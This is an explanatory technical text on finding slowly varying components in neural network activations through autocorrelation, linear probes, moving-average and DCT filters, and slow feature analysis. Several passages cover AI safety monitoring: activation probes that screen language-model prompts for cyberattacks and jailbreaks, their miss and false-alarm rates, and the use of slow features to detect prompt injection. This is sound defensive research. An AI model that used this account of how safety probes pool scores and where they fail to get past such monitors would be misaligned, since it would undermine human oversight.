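# Separating slowly varying components from fast signals in neural network activations

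## What it means for part of an activation to be slow

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model, each layer computes a new vector at every token (a word or a piece of a word), often with thousands of entries. In a network that acts in a game or a simulated environment, each layer computes one for every action. Over T steps, a layer produces a sequence of vectors x_1, ..., x_T, called its activation trajectory. This is a time series in many dimensions, like a recording from many neurons at once, and many of the statistical methods for analysing it come from neuroscience.

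Some of the information in a trajectory, such as the identity of the current token, changes at every step. Other information lasts for tens or thousands of steps, such as the topic of a document, the stage a task has reached, or how much reward an agent has recently earned. These variables are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly and the network may or may not represent them. Isolating them has practical uses. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that slow features of a language model's activations kept a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model reads) detectable over long contexts.

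Every timescale depends on the chosen unit of time. A step can be a token, a turn in a conversation, a trial in a repeated experiment or an action in an environment. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) compared activations across token positions. In a grid-world experiment with language-model agents, *Represented but Not Used* (2026) probed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which gives one vector per action. In neuroscience, timescales also depend on the measuring instrument. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates from the same hierarchy of brain areas and found timescales of tens to hundreds of milliseconds in the firing of neurons but seconds in functional MRI, partly because blood flow responds slowly.

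### Reading a quantity out of the activations

A linear probe is the usual way to test whether activations carry a known quantity f_t. It predicts f_t as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w · x_t + b, with weights chosen to make the mean squared error small. R-squared measures how accurate the predictions are, and equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of f_t. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean.

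A high R-squared from a linear probe is weaker evidence of a linear representation than it looks, because enough random features will make almost any smooth function of the input linearly readable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two latent variables through networks with random weights. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. The difference from a trained network appeared only when they reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the variables. The variables then explained about 20% of the variance in the random network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

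A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Represented but Not Used*, action values were linearly decodable from the agents' hidden states but did not determine the agents' choices.

### Autocorrelation and timescale

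Let s_t be a single number computed from the activation vector at step t, with its mean subtracted. Its autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between s_t and s_(t-k). For a whole vector, Cagnetta and Acevedo use the average dot product between standardised activations k positions apart.

The standard model of a slow signal is the first-order autoregressive process,

s_t = r s_(t-1) + e_t,

where r lies between 0 and 1 and e_t is fresh noise, independent of everything earlier. At each step the signal keeps a fraction r of its previous value and receives a new random push. Multiplying both sides by s_(t-k) and averaging removes the noise term, so the autocorrelation at lag k is r times the autocorrelation at lag k-1. It follows that the autocorrelation at lag k equals r^k.

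The timescale is the number of steps over which this curve falls by a stated factor. The half-life, the number of steps it takes to fall by half, is ln(0.5)/ln(r). It is about 13.5 steps for r = 0.95 and about 69 for r = 0.99, so a small change in r near 1 changes the half-life a lot. Many papers instead use the number of steps it takes to fall to 1/e, about 37%, which is 19.5 and 99.5 for the same two values of r. The timescale in steps also depends on how many tokens each step covers. A signal with r = 0.99 per token, sampled once every 100 tokens, has an autocorrelation of only 0.37 between successive samples.

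Real activations may not follow this model. Riegner, Davenport and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating fMRI Timescale Maps*, treat it as an approximation to whatever process produced the data, and compare two ways of fitting it. One regresses each value on the previous value, and the other fits an exponential curve to the autocorrelation at many lags. The two methods agree if the process is first-order autoregressive, but otherwise give different estimates, even with unlimited data. Both also assume that the signal's statistics stay the same throughout the run. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that this assumption fails for language models, where the autocorrelation of activations changes with position in the text.

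### Constant, predictable, persistent, large

A slow component is a function of the activations whose value changes little from one step to the next, relative to its total variance. Slow feature analysis, a method for finding such functions, measures this change with the delta value, which is the mean squared change per step of a signal scaled to unit variance. Four other properties are often mistaken for slowness.

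The reference to variance excludes constant functions, which a method that only minimised change would otherwise choose. Training can fail this way. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one group of learned features to take similar values on neighbouring tokens, and needs a second loss term, which discourages similarity between different text samples, to stop those features from becoming constant.

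A quantity that is fixed within each run but differs between runs, such as the language of a document, is harder to classify. It varies a lot across documents but not within any one of them, so it looks extremely slow when many documents are pooled. Cagnetta and Acevedo found this component in real text, where autocorrelation at long lags reached a plateau instead of falling to zero. The plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens' positions within each sequence, which destroys temporal order, but disappeared when they subtracted each sequence's own mean. An analyst has to decide before measuring whether differences between runs count as slow variation.

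Predictability is also distinct from slowness, since a signal that flips sign at every step is perfectly predictable and as fast as a signal can be. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (Creutzig and Sprekeler, 2008) derives how the two are related for Gaussian signals, linear functions and prediction one step ahead. If c is the autocorrelation at lag 1, the mean squared change is 2(1 - c), and the share of variance that the previous value leaves unexplained is 1 - c². A signal is therefore slow only when c is near 1, but it is equally predictable when c is near -1, and only white noise, with c = 0, is unpredictable. This mismatch arises because time is discrete, as it is in every activation trajectory.

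Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from the preceding context and a remainder, and they describe the predictable part as slow-moving. That is reasonable for topics and events in a story. But in a table that alternates names and prices, the predictable part could include something that changes every few tokens.

Persistence is how much of a rise in activation remains after the event that caused it. Luo and colleagues take each step at which a feature fires and measure how far the activation still points along that feature's direction some number of tokens later. Their scale runs from 1, when the whole initial rise remains, to 0, when the activation is back at its baseline. In the autoregressive model, a push of size 1 shrinks to r^k after k steps, so persistence follows the same curve as the autocorrelation. In real systems the two can differ. Zeraati and colleagues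 separate the timescale of a neuron's spontaneous fluctuations from the timescale of its response to a stimulus or task. Both lengthen along the hierarchy of brain areas, but they are uncorrelated at the level of single neurons, so a neuron with slow spontaneous fluctuations may still have a brief response to a stimulus.

A slow component can have low variance, so principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, can miss it. In *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process*, Owens, Fulcher and Tamaki (2026) tried to recover a slowly changing parameter from two dozen statistics computed over sliding windows of a signal. They note that only a few of the statistics may respond to the parameter, while others correlate with each other by construction and create high-variance directions unrelated to it. The same problem can occur even when the objective includes time.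 A time-lagged autoencoder, for example, compresses the present state of a system and reconstructs a later state from the compressed version. In a test case in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery* (2019), it returned a high-variance direction instead of the slowest one, because errors along high-variance directions dominate the reconstruction loss.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that an unregularised probe can give very large weights to irrelevant low-variance directions. The probe weights each principal direction by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has some covariance with the target by chance, and dividing by a tiny variance turns this into a large weight. They probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, then replaced the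 activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's activation. With the unregularised probe, the model's output was no closer to the second person's decade of birth than with no intervention. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a direction that roughly halved the error. It is therefore reasonable to look for slow quantities in low-variance directions, but an unregularised probe is a poor way to find them.

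### Four hard cases

The table applies the definition to simple signals, each scaled to mean zero and variance one. The last column gives the share of the next value's variance that the best forecast from all past values explains.

| Signal | Mean squared change per step | Predictable share |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2 | 0% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.99 | 0.02 | 98% |
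| Two-state switch, 2.5% chance per step | 0.10 | 90% |
| Sine wave, period 4 steps | 2 | 100% |
| Sine wave, period 200 steps | 0.001 | 100% |
| Steady ramp over 1,000 steps | 0.000012 | 100% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.99, plus white noise of nine times its variance | 1.8 | 6% |

A state that switches between two values, staying at each for 40 steps on average, has exactly the same autocorrelation as the autoregressive signal with r = 0.95. It counts as slow even though each switch covers the state's full range in one step. An agent that gradually loses confidence in a plan and one that drops the plan in a single step therefore cannot be distinguished by autocorrelation alone, only by looking at individual runs.

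A sine wave is predictable whether it is fast or slow. For example, a sine wave with a period of four steps has the same mean squared change per step as white noise of the same variance, but each value is exactly the negative of the value two steps before. A sine wave also has no decay timescale, because its autocorrelation keeps oscillating without dying out.

The ramp is far slower than any of the others, and the gap widens as the run gets longer. After scaling to unit variance, the ramp's mean squared change is about 12/T², so doubling the length of the run divides it by four. For an autoregressive signal with r = 0.99, the value stays at 0.02 regardless of the run's length. In a long enough run, anything that climbs steadily will therefore look slower than a latent quantity that fluctuates. The obvious candidates are time-index variables, which record only how far the run has progressed.

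In the last row, a slow signal is added to much larger fast noise, and the sum looks almost entirely fast. Its autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.099, so regressing each value on the previous one would give a 1/e timescale of less than half a step, although the slow part's timescale is 99.5 steps. The slow signal shows up only as a small autocorrelation that decays slowly and is still 0.06 at lag 50. Whether a function of the current activations can recover the signal depends on the other directions. If a second direction carries only the same noise, subtracting the right multiple of it removes the noise and leaves the slow signal. If no direction does, only averaging over steps will help, and this adds a delay.

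### An agent with irregular pay

The running example is an agent that earns a reward of either one unit or nothing, at random, for each action. In lean periods 5% of actions earn a reward, in rich periods 20% do, and each period lasts a few hundred actions. Each action is one step. The agent can't tell from a single reward which kind of period it is in, since 20 actions bring one reward on average in a lean period and four in a rich one. It has to combine rewards over tens of actions, for instance in an exponential moving average, a running average in which older rewards count for less.

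An estimate of the recent reward rate can help a foraging agent decide when to leave a patch of food. Ecologists define an animal's reward rate as its food intake divided by time. According to the marginal value theorem, on which *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) builds, an animal maximises its intake by leaving a patch when the current rate drops below the average for the whole environment. An agent that learned this rule would need something like a recent reward rate in its activations. But the agent might instead have learned a cruder habit, such as leaving after a fixed number of actions, and carry no estimate.

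A slow component that rises in this agent during rich periods could represent the recent reward rate, but it could also represent expected future reward, which rises at the same times. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for expected reward in the hidden states of language models, and a high reading on such a probe would be little evidence of how much reward had recently arrived. The component could also be a ramp, like the one in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), where activity in a trained agent's recurrent layer climbed during each visit to a patch, more steeply on visits that ended early. Rewards in those patches shrank exponentially during a visit, so time in the patch, falling reward and the approaching decision to leave all changed together.

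A method may extract a slow component from the trajectory that is not the quantity one was looking for. The trajectory alone can show whether a component is slow, but identifying the component requires comparing it with something outside the trajectory, such as the record of rewards, a clock or an experiment that varies one of these while holding the other fixed. When Owens and colleagues applied their method to overnight sleep recordings, they had an outside measure, depth of sleep, and the slowest component closely tracked it. Such a match is not guaranteed. *How slow is slow?* (2009) documents cases in which slow feature analysis, applied to a system with a slow driving force, returned signals slower than the force.

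## Averaging and frequency filters along the sequence

The simplest way to isolate the slow part of an activation trajectory is to average over steps. Averaging partly cancels fast fluctuations and leaves almost intact any component that hardly changes over the averaging span. A filter generalises this by replacing each value in a series with a weighted sum of values at nearby steps. An analyst can filter each dimension of the activation vector separately, or one number computed from the vector, such as a probe's score.

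Averaging and frequency filters need the activations in their original order, which common tools don't always preserve. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) notes that a standard library for learning feature dictionaries loads activations from a randomised buffer, which destroys their temporal structure.

### The exponential moving average

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a fraction 1 - a of its previous value and adds a fraction a of the new input u_t:

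m_t = (1 - a) m_(t-1) + a u_t.

Substituting the same formula for m_(t-1), then for m_(t-2), and so on gives

m_t = a [u_t + (1 - a) u_(t-1) + (1 - a)² u_(t-2) + ...].

An input that arrived j steps ago therefore has weight a(1 - a)^j. The weights add up to 1 and halve every ln(0.5)/ln(1 - a) steps, which is the EMA's half-life. The mean lag is the average age of the inputs under these weights. Summing j × a(1 - a)^j over all j gives (1 - a)/a. If the input rises at a constant rate, a long-running EMA follows it exactly that many steps behind.

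To find the noise reduction, let the input be white noise with variance s². The variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the variance of the average is

s² a² [1 + (1 - a)² + (1 - a)⁴ + ...] = s² a/(2 - a).

Suppose one activation of the agent with irregular pay equals 1 in rich periods and -1 in lean ones, plus white noise with a standard deviation of 2. At a single action, the sign of the activation indicates the wrong kind of period 31% of the time. An EMA with a = 0.05 cuts the noise variance from 4 to 4 × 0.05/1.95, or about 0.10. Once the average has settled, its sign is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The average has a mean lag of 0.95/0.05 = 19 actions, which is acceptable when periods last a few hundred actions but makes it useless when they last 20. A smaller a removes more noise but increases the lag. The EMA multiplies the noise variance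 by a/(2 - a), which equals 1/(2L + 1) for a mean lag of L, so halving the remaining variance roughly doubles the lag.

### Window means and the fast remainder

A sliding-window mean gives equal weight to the last M inputs and none to older ones. It divides the variance of white noise by M and has a mean lag of (M - 1)/2 steps. A window of M = (2 - a)/a steps has the same noise reduction and mean lag as the EMA. For a = 0.05, that is 39 steps.

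After a sudden switch, the EMA covers half the distance to the new level in 14 steps and the window mean in 20. The window mean reaches the new level after 39 steps, when the EMA still has 14% of the change left to cover. The window mean removes a fast cycle completely if the cycle fits into the window a whole number of times. A 26-step cycle, which fits one and a half times into 39 steps, keeps 21% of its amplitude and is inverted relative to the cycle at the middle of the window.

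The choice between an EMA and a window mean often depends on memory, since an EMA stores one number and a window mean stores the last M. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to screen a language model's conversations for dangerous content, averaging the scores over 16-token windows. At inference they replaced the window with an EMA to save memory.

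Subtracting the average from the input leaves the fast part, u_t - m_t. The EMA is a low-pass filter, and subtracting it from the input gives a high-pass filter. If an oscillation flips sign at every step, an EMA multiplies its amplitude by a/(2 - a). *Momentum Attention* (2026) reports this factor as about 5.3% for a = 0.1, whereas taking differences between successive values doubles the amplitude. The paper adds such differences to a transformer's attention layers to capture changes from token to token. Smoothing the differences with an EMA cancelled the benefit.

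Subtracting the EMA also distorts the fast part. A lasting switch in the input appears in u_t - m_t as a jump that fades with the EMA's half-life, so a persistent state can look like a brief event. The subtraction also makes successive values of white noise slightly anticorrelated, with an autocorrelation of -a/2 at lag 1. Plain differencing is the extreme case. *Messing Up Texas?*, a re-analysis of data on executions and homicides, shows that differencing white noise produces a spurious autocorrelation of -0.5.

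### Averaging a probe's score

Let c_0, c_1, c_2, ... be the weights of a filter, adding up to 1. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b,

w · (c_0 x_t + c_1 x_(t-1) + ...) + b = c_0 (w · x_t + b) + c_1 (w · x_(t-1) + b) + ...

The left side is the probe's score on averaged activations, and the right side is the average of its scores on the raw activations. Because they are equal, an analyst with a probe can filter one number per step instead of thousands of activation dimensions. The identity also shows that the filter treats every direction in activation space alike, so it cannot identify the direction along which the raw activations already varied slowly. Finding that direction requires labels or a method that chooses a direction, such as slow feature analysis.

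The identity applies to a fixed w. Fitting a probe to averaged activations can give a different w from fitting it to raw ones, because averaging changes how much noise each direction contributes. This may partly explain why smoothing the scores during training lowered the success rate of recorded jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) in tests by Cunningham and colleagues. The rate fell further when they also gave high-scoring tokens more weight in the loss.

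The EMA probe is a current use of filtered scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, introduced it because a mean over a long input dilutes a short dangerous passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained a linear probe on the mean activation of each prompt, then scored each token of a new prompt separately and computed

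EMA_0 = 0, EMA_j = a f(x_j) + (1 - a) EMA_(j-1), with a = 0.5,

where f(x_j) is the score of token j. The prompt's final score is the largest EMA_j. The original version first squashed each token's score to between 0 and 1, which limits how far one extreme token can lift the average. With raw scores there is no such limit.

At a = 0.5, the half-life and mean lag are both one token, and the EMA reduces noise as much as a three-token window does. An EMA probe with this setting therefore detects short peaks and would track slow signals poorly.

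In tests by Kramár and colleagues on very long prompts containing an attack, the EMA probe missed 1.73% of attacks, while the linear probe with a plain mean missed 99.13%. But the EMA probe also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the mean, and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, against 8.20%. On a combined error that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, it did worse than the mean, at 8.63% against 6.18%. The probe they selected scored 2.64%. It takes the maximum of attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows, but it also passes the activations through a small nonlinear network first, so pooling alone doesn't explain the gap. Taking a maximum probably accounts for some of the EMA probe's false alarms, because a longer input offers more chances for a high average to occur by luck, and the score therefore tends to rise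 with length even in harmless text.

The best way to pool depends on how the quantity is spread over the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Averaging over 40-token windows and taking the highest average worked worse overall than the plain mean or either of two kinds of learned weighting. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens, whereas the maximum uses only one window.

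### Filtering by frequency

An EMA separates slow from fast only gradually. With a = 0.05, a sine wave with a period of 122 steps loses half its variance, and one with a period of 20 steps still keeps 16% of its amplitude. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) allows a sharp cut. It rewrites a series of N values x_0, ..., x_(N-1) as a sum of N cosine waves, and measures the amount of each wave by

f_k = sum over n of x_n cos[π k (n + 1/2)/N], for k = 0, ..., N - 1.

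The first coefficient, f_0, is N times the mean of the series. Wave k completes a cycle every 2N/k steps, so larger k means faster change. A low-pass filter sets all coefficients with k above a threshold to zero and then inverts the transform. A high-pass filter removes those with k below a threshold instead, and a band-pass filter keeps only those with k between two thresholds.

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, applied this to each dimension of the activations of BERT, an early language model that reads a whole passage at once. They split the spectrum into five bands and trained separate linear classifiers on each band to tag words with their part of speech, classify utterances in telephone conversations (as an apology or a hedge, for example), and identify which newsgroup a document came from.

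| Band (intended scale) | DCT indices | Period as listed, in tokens | Period by the formula, N = 512 | Task it did best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (word) | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high (clause) | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | |
| Mid (sentence) | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Type of utterance |
| Mid-low (paragraph) | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | |
| Low (document) | 0–1 | 256 and over | 1,024 and the constant | Topic |

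The periods Tamkin and colleagues list are about a quarter as long as their formula gives. A series with one value per token can't contain a period shorter than two tokens, so the formula's periods are the ones to use. By the formula, the low band for a 512-token input contains only the mean and half a cosine cycle, which slopes in one direction from the first token to the last.

Compared with the unfiltered activations, the low band was much better at identifying topics and the high band was somewhat worse at tagging parts of speech. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) repeated both tests in *Spectral Probing* and measured topic accuracy at 71.2% with the low band and 41.3% without filtering. This gap is less remarkable given that the low band provides the classifier with roughly the document average at every token, while the unfiltered classifier has to name the topic from one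 token's activations. Every token in a document also has the same newsgroup label, so the test measures differences between documents and provides little evidence about slow change within one.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the frequency bands into the model with a "prism layer", which divides BERT's 768 final activations into five groups and restricts each group to one band. After further training on filling in masked words, the model with this layer classified topics with 51.0% accuracy, against 32.2% for a BERT trained equally long without it. Accuracy on types of utterance rose from 47.1% to 54.0%, and accuracy on parts of speech fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. Using only the lowest-frequency group gave 45.1% accuracy on topics, and using only the highest-frequency group gave 5.3%. Putting a prism layer after every layer of the network worked less well, perhaps because it removed information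 that later layers needed.

With fixed bands, the analyst has to guess the cut-offs. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency, together with the classifier. For topic classification, the learned filter kept almost nothing but the lowest frequencies and reached 72.1% accuracy, barely better than the fixed low band. For part-of-speech tagging, it kept some of every frequency and reached 95.9%, about five points above the best fixed band but only 0.1 above using no filter. Across seven tasks in six languages, filtering helped most when the label describes a whole text. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 44.1% to 56.3%. The filters learned for different languages overlapped by 94% to 98%.

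In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* (2024), Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues split BERT's activations into eight timescale bands, from 2–4 words to more than 256, and used them to predict brain activity in nine people who read and listened to the same stories. Across brain locations, the best-matching timescale during reading correlated with the one during listening, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the person. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) found that the spectrum of a transformer's word embeddings is almost flat, and that deeper layers concentrate more of their energy at low frequencies. *FreqKV* (2025) uses a similar concentration to compress the vectors that attention layers store for earlier tokens.

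Low-frequency components don't always carry the topic, however. *FourierSampler* (2026) sorted the tokens of encyclopedia text by whether low or high frequencies dominated their final-layer activations. Conjunctions and prepositions were the most likely to fall in the low-frequency group, while nouns, which we would expect to carry most of the topic, were the most likely to fall in the high-frequency group.

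Removing fast components also doesn't reliably improve a classifier. In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) kept the lowest 40% of frequencies in the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and classified what users of a banking service, and of a broader assistant, were asking for. With learned weighting of tokens, the filter lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 90.7 to 84.5 on clean banking queries and from 90.3 to 90.2 on queries with added small talk. Something besides the loss of fast information, such as the handling of padding, probably contributed to the larger drop. A filter that keeps the zero frequency can't change the mean over a full sequence, yet mean-pooled scores fell by 6.5 points on clean banking queries, while staying within 0.2 points on the other three datasets. Even without the clean banking queries, the filter didn't consistently improve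 scores.

### What filters distort

The lag of an average is easy to allow for when a quantity drifts, but harder when it jumps. If the agent abandons a plan in a single step, an EMA with a = 0.05 takes 45 steps to cover 90% of the change. The smoothed record then looks as if the agent slowly lost confidence, and only the unsmoothed activations show that the change was sudden.

A centred window, which *An extension of the iterated moving average* describes as a common design, avoids the lag by averaging over the same number of steps before and after the current one. DCT filters also use later steps, because they compute each output from the whole sequence. Using later steps matters little in BERT, where every activation can already depend on later words, but in a model that processes text from left to right, it adds information that the network didn't have at the current step. Smoothing an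 attack probe's scores with a centred 39-token window could make them start to rise 19 tokens before the attack begins.

Researchers who decode brain states from scalp recordings (EEG) know this problem well. In *Anticipatory attention is a stable state induced by transient control mechanisms*, a classifier identified with above-chance accuracy which of three cues a person would see, before the cue appeared. The paper attributes this to a filter that kept only frequencies below 6 Hz. High accuracy does not rule out the problem. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* found that narrow filtering gave some of the highest decoding accuracies but made their timing hard to interpret. One remedy is to repeat the analysis with a weaker filter. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* lowered its high-pass cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01 Hz and obtained nearly identical results.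 To support a claim that a network represents something in advance, the filter should use only past steps.

Filters can also mix separate texts. Training pipelines often join several documents into one sequence, and with a = 0.05, an EMA that runs across a boundary still gives the previous document 36% of the weight after 20 tokens. A filter based on the Fourier transform can also mix the two ends of a sequence, because it treats the last token as adjacent to the first. Restarting the EMA at each boundary keeps the previous document out, but if it restarts from zero, its weights add up to only 1 - (1 - a)^t after t steps, or 64% after 20. For an activation with a constant nonzero mean, the EMA then climbs at the start of every document, which resembles a representation of elapsed time. Dividing the EMA by 1 - (1 - a)^t removes the climb.

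### Slowness made by the filter

A filter can turn pure noise into a slow signal. Suppose twelve tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and -1 for tails, come out as

1, -1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 1, -1, -1, -1, 1, -1.

The means of each four successive tosses are

0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5.

The tosses are independent, but their averages look like a state that held steady and then switched. Neighbouring averages share three of their four tosses, so over a long sequence their correlation is 0.75. An EMA also introduces correlation. With white noise as input and a = 0.05, its formula is that of a first-order autoregressive process with r = 0.95, so the output's autocorrelation has a half-life of 13.5 steps, which comes entirely from the filter.

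Statisticians call this the Slutsky-Yule effect. Slutzky (1937) gave the classic account in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, an English version of work from 1927. He applied a moving average to numbers drawn in a lottery and obtained waves that resembled business cycles. The effect also appears in routine data analysis, as in *Forecasting extremely high ischemic stroke incidence*, where a seven-day rolling sum of stroke counts introduced an autocorrelation that became negligible at a lag of six days. This is close to the seven-day lag at which it would vanish if the counts were independent.

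Sources disagree about whether such waves are spurious. Weisstein, in *Slutzky-Yule Effect*, defines the effect as an oscillation that may be absent from the original data. Pollock, in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data*, argues that the filters economists now commonly use can't induce spurious fluctuations. A linear filter with fixed weights only strengthens or weakens frequencies that its input already contains, and white noise contains all of them equally. The slow waves were therefore already a tiny part of the coin-toss data, but it is a mistake to read them as evidence of a slow process.

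The share of variance that survives the filter helps to detect this mistake. An EMA with a = 0.05 leaves 2.6% of the variance of white noise. It leaves about 19% of the variance of the agent's noisy activation when rich and lean periods last 300 actions each. For real activations, shuffling the steps within each run and applying the same filter gives the baseline. Any timescale or autocorrelation computed after filtering needs to be compared with that baseline. Smoothing also makes unrelated signals more likely to correlate strongly by chance, so a close match between a filtered activation and a filtered reward record is weaker evidence than the same match between the raw series.

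## Slow feature analysis

Slow feature analysis (SFA) can find, without labels, the direction of activation space that varies most slowly, or more generally the slowest function of the activations, which a filter cannot do. In *Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) used it in a simple model of the visual system. The light reaching one receptor in the retina changes with every small eye movement, whereas the objects in view change over seconds. A slow function of many receptors' signals is therefore likely to carry information about the objects. Their network learned to recognise one-dimensional patterns regardless of position, size or contrast, depending on how the patterns varied during training.

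### The optimisation problem

SFA starts from an activation trajectory x_1, ..., x_T and a family of allowed functions, such as all weighted sums of the activations plus a constant. It finds functions g_1, g_2, ... whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(x_t) have the smallest possible delta value,

Δ(y_j) = average over t of [y_j(t+1) - y_j(t)]²,

under three constraints: each output has zero mean, each has unit variance, and each is uncorrelated with all the outputs before it.

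Unit variance is needed because shrinking a signal also shrinks its changes. Dividing a signal by 10 divides its mean squared change by 100 without making it any slower in a useful sense. The zero-mean constraint excludes a constant output of 1, which never changes and has an average square of 1. According to *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025), leaving this constraint out does little harm. If the allowed functions include constants, the constant becomes the first output and the others stay the same. Without decorrelation, the second output would be a copy of the first. Decorrelation also orders the outputs, because each one is the slowest signal uncorrelated with all those before it.

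Expanding the square proves the relation Δ = 2(1 - c) mentioned earlier, where c is the autocorrelation at lag 1. The average of [y(t+1) - y(t)]² is the average of y(t+1)², plus the average of y(t)², minus twice the average of y(t+1)y(t). The two squares each average 1, apart from a small effect of the first and last steps, and the average product is c. Since c lies between -1 and 1, Δ lies between 0 and 4. Only a constant signal would reach 0, while a signal that flips between 1 and -1 at every step reaches 4.

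### The algorithm

Wiskott (2003), in *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis*, describes the method in four steps.

1. Expand the input, if the slow quantity may be a nonlinear function of it. A common choice adds all squares and pairwise products of the inputs.
2. Whiten the result. Subtract the mean, rotate to the principal components and divide each by its standard deviation, which gives vectors z_t whose entries are uncorrelated and have unit variance.
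3. Compute the differences z_(t+1) - z_t and their covariance matrix D.
4. Take the eigenvectors of D with the smallest eigenvalues. For each eigenvector a, the output is y(t) = a · z_t.

After whitening, the output a · z_t has zero mean and its variance is the squared length of a, so any vector of length 1 gives unit variance. Perpendicular vectors give uncorrelated outputs. Among vectors of length 1, the delta value aᵀDa is smallest when a is the eigenvector of D with the smallest eigenvalue, and it then equals that eigenvalue. SFA therefore finds the best solution within the chosen family directly, without iterative training, which could stop at a poor one. The sign of each output is arbitrary.

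The expansion matters when no weighted sum of the inputs is slow. Suppose an activation equals A_t or -A_t at each step, with the sign chosen at random and A_t changing slowly. The activation is as fast as white noise, but its square is A_t², which is slow. However, the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the input. An input with N dimensions has N + N(N+1)/2 monomials of degree one or two, which is 5 for two dimensions and about 8.4 million for 4,096, so linear SFA is usually the only practical choice for whole activation vectors.

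An analyst can also skip the whitening. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs and C' that of their step-to-step differences. The weights w then solve the generalised eigenvalue problem

C' w = Δ C w,

and the smallest eigenvalues Δ again belong to the slowest outputs. Konen (2009), in *On the numeric stability of the SFA implementation sfa-tk*, proved that the two forms are equivalent only if C has full rank, meaning that no weighted sum of the inputs is constant.

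### A slow signal under a larger fast one

Take two activations,

x1 = s + 3f and x2 = s - 3f,

where s is a slow signal with an autocorrelation of 0.99, f is white noise independent of s, and both have unit variance. Each activation has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a mean squared change of 0.02 + 9 × 2 = 18.02. Its delta value is therefore 1.80, and on its own it looks almost like noise.

The covariance of x1 and x2 is 1 - 9 = -8. The principal components are the difference (x1 - x2)/√2, with a variance of 18, and the sum (x1 + x2)/√2, with a variance of 2. Principal component analysis therefore ranks f first, with 90% of the total variance.

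Whitening rescales the components to (x1 + x2)/2 = s and (x1 - x2)/6 = f, so neither is favored for being larger. The covariance matrix of their differences between time steps has 0.02 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SFA therefore returns s, the average of the two activations, with a delta value of 0.02.

This recovery is exact because f cancels. Now replace s in both activations by s + n, where n is white noise of variance v. No weighted sum can separate s from n, so SFA returns s + n, scaled to unit variance, with

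Δ = (0.02 + 2v)/(1 + v).

| Noise variance v | Delta value | Correlation of the output with s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Noise with only 1% of the signal's variance doubles the delta value, although the output is still almost identical to s. At v = 0.1, the output has the same delta value as a clean signal with an autocorrelation of 0.9, whose half-life is under 7 steps, compared with 69 for s. With slightly more noise, SFA would rank the clean but much faster signal first.

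SFA can reduce noise by averaging across dimensions, which adds no delay. If 100 activations each carry s with independent noise of variance 1, their average has a noise variance of 0.01 and a delta value of 0.04, and SFA can find that average.

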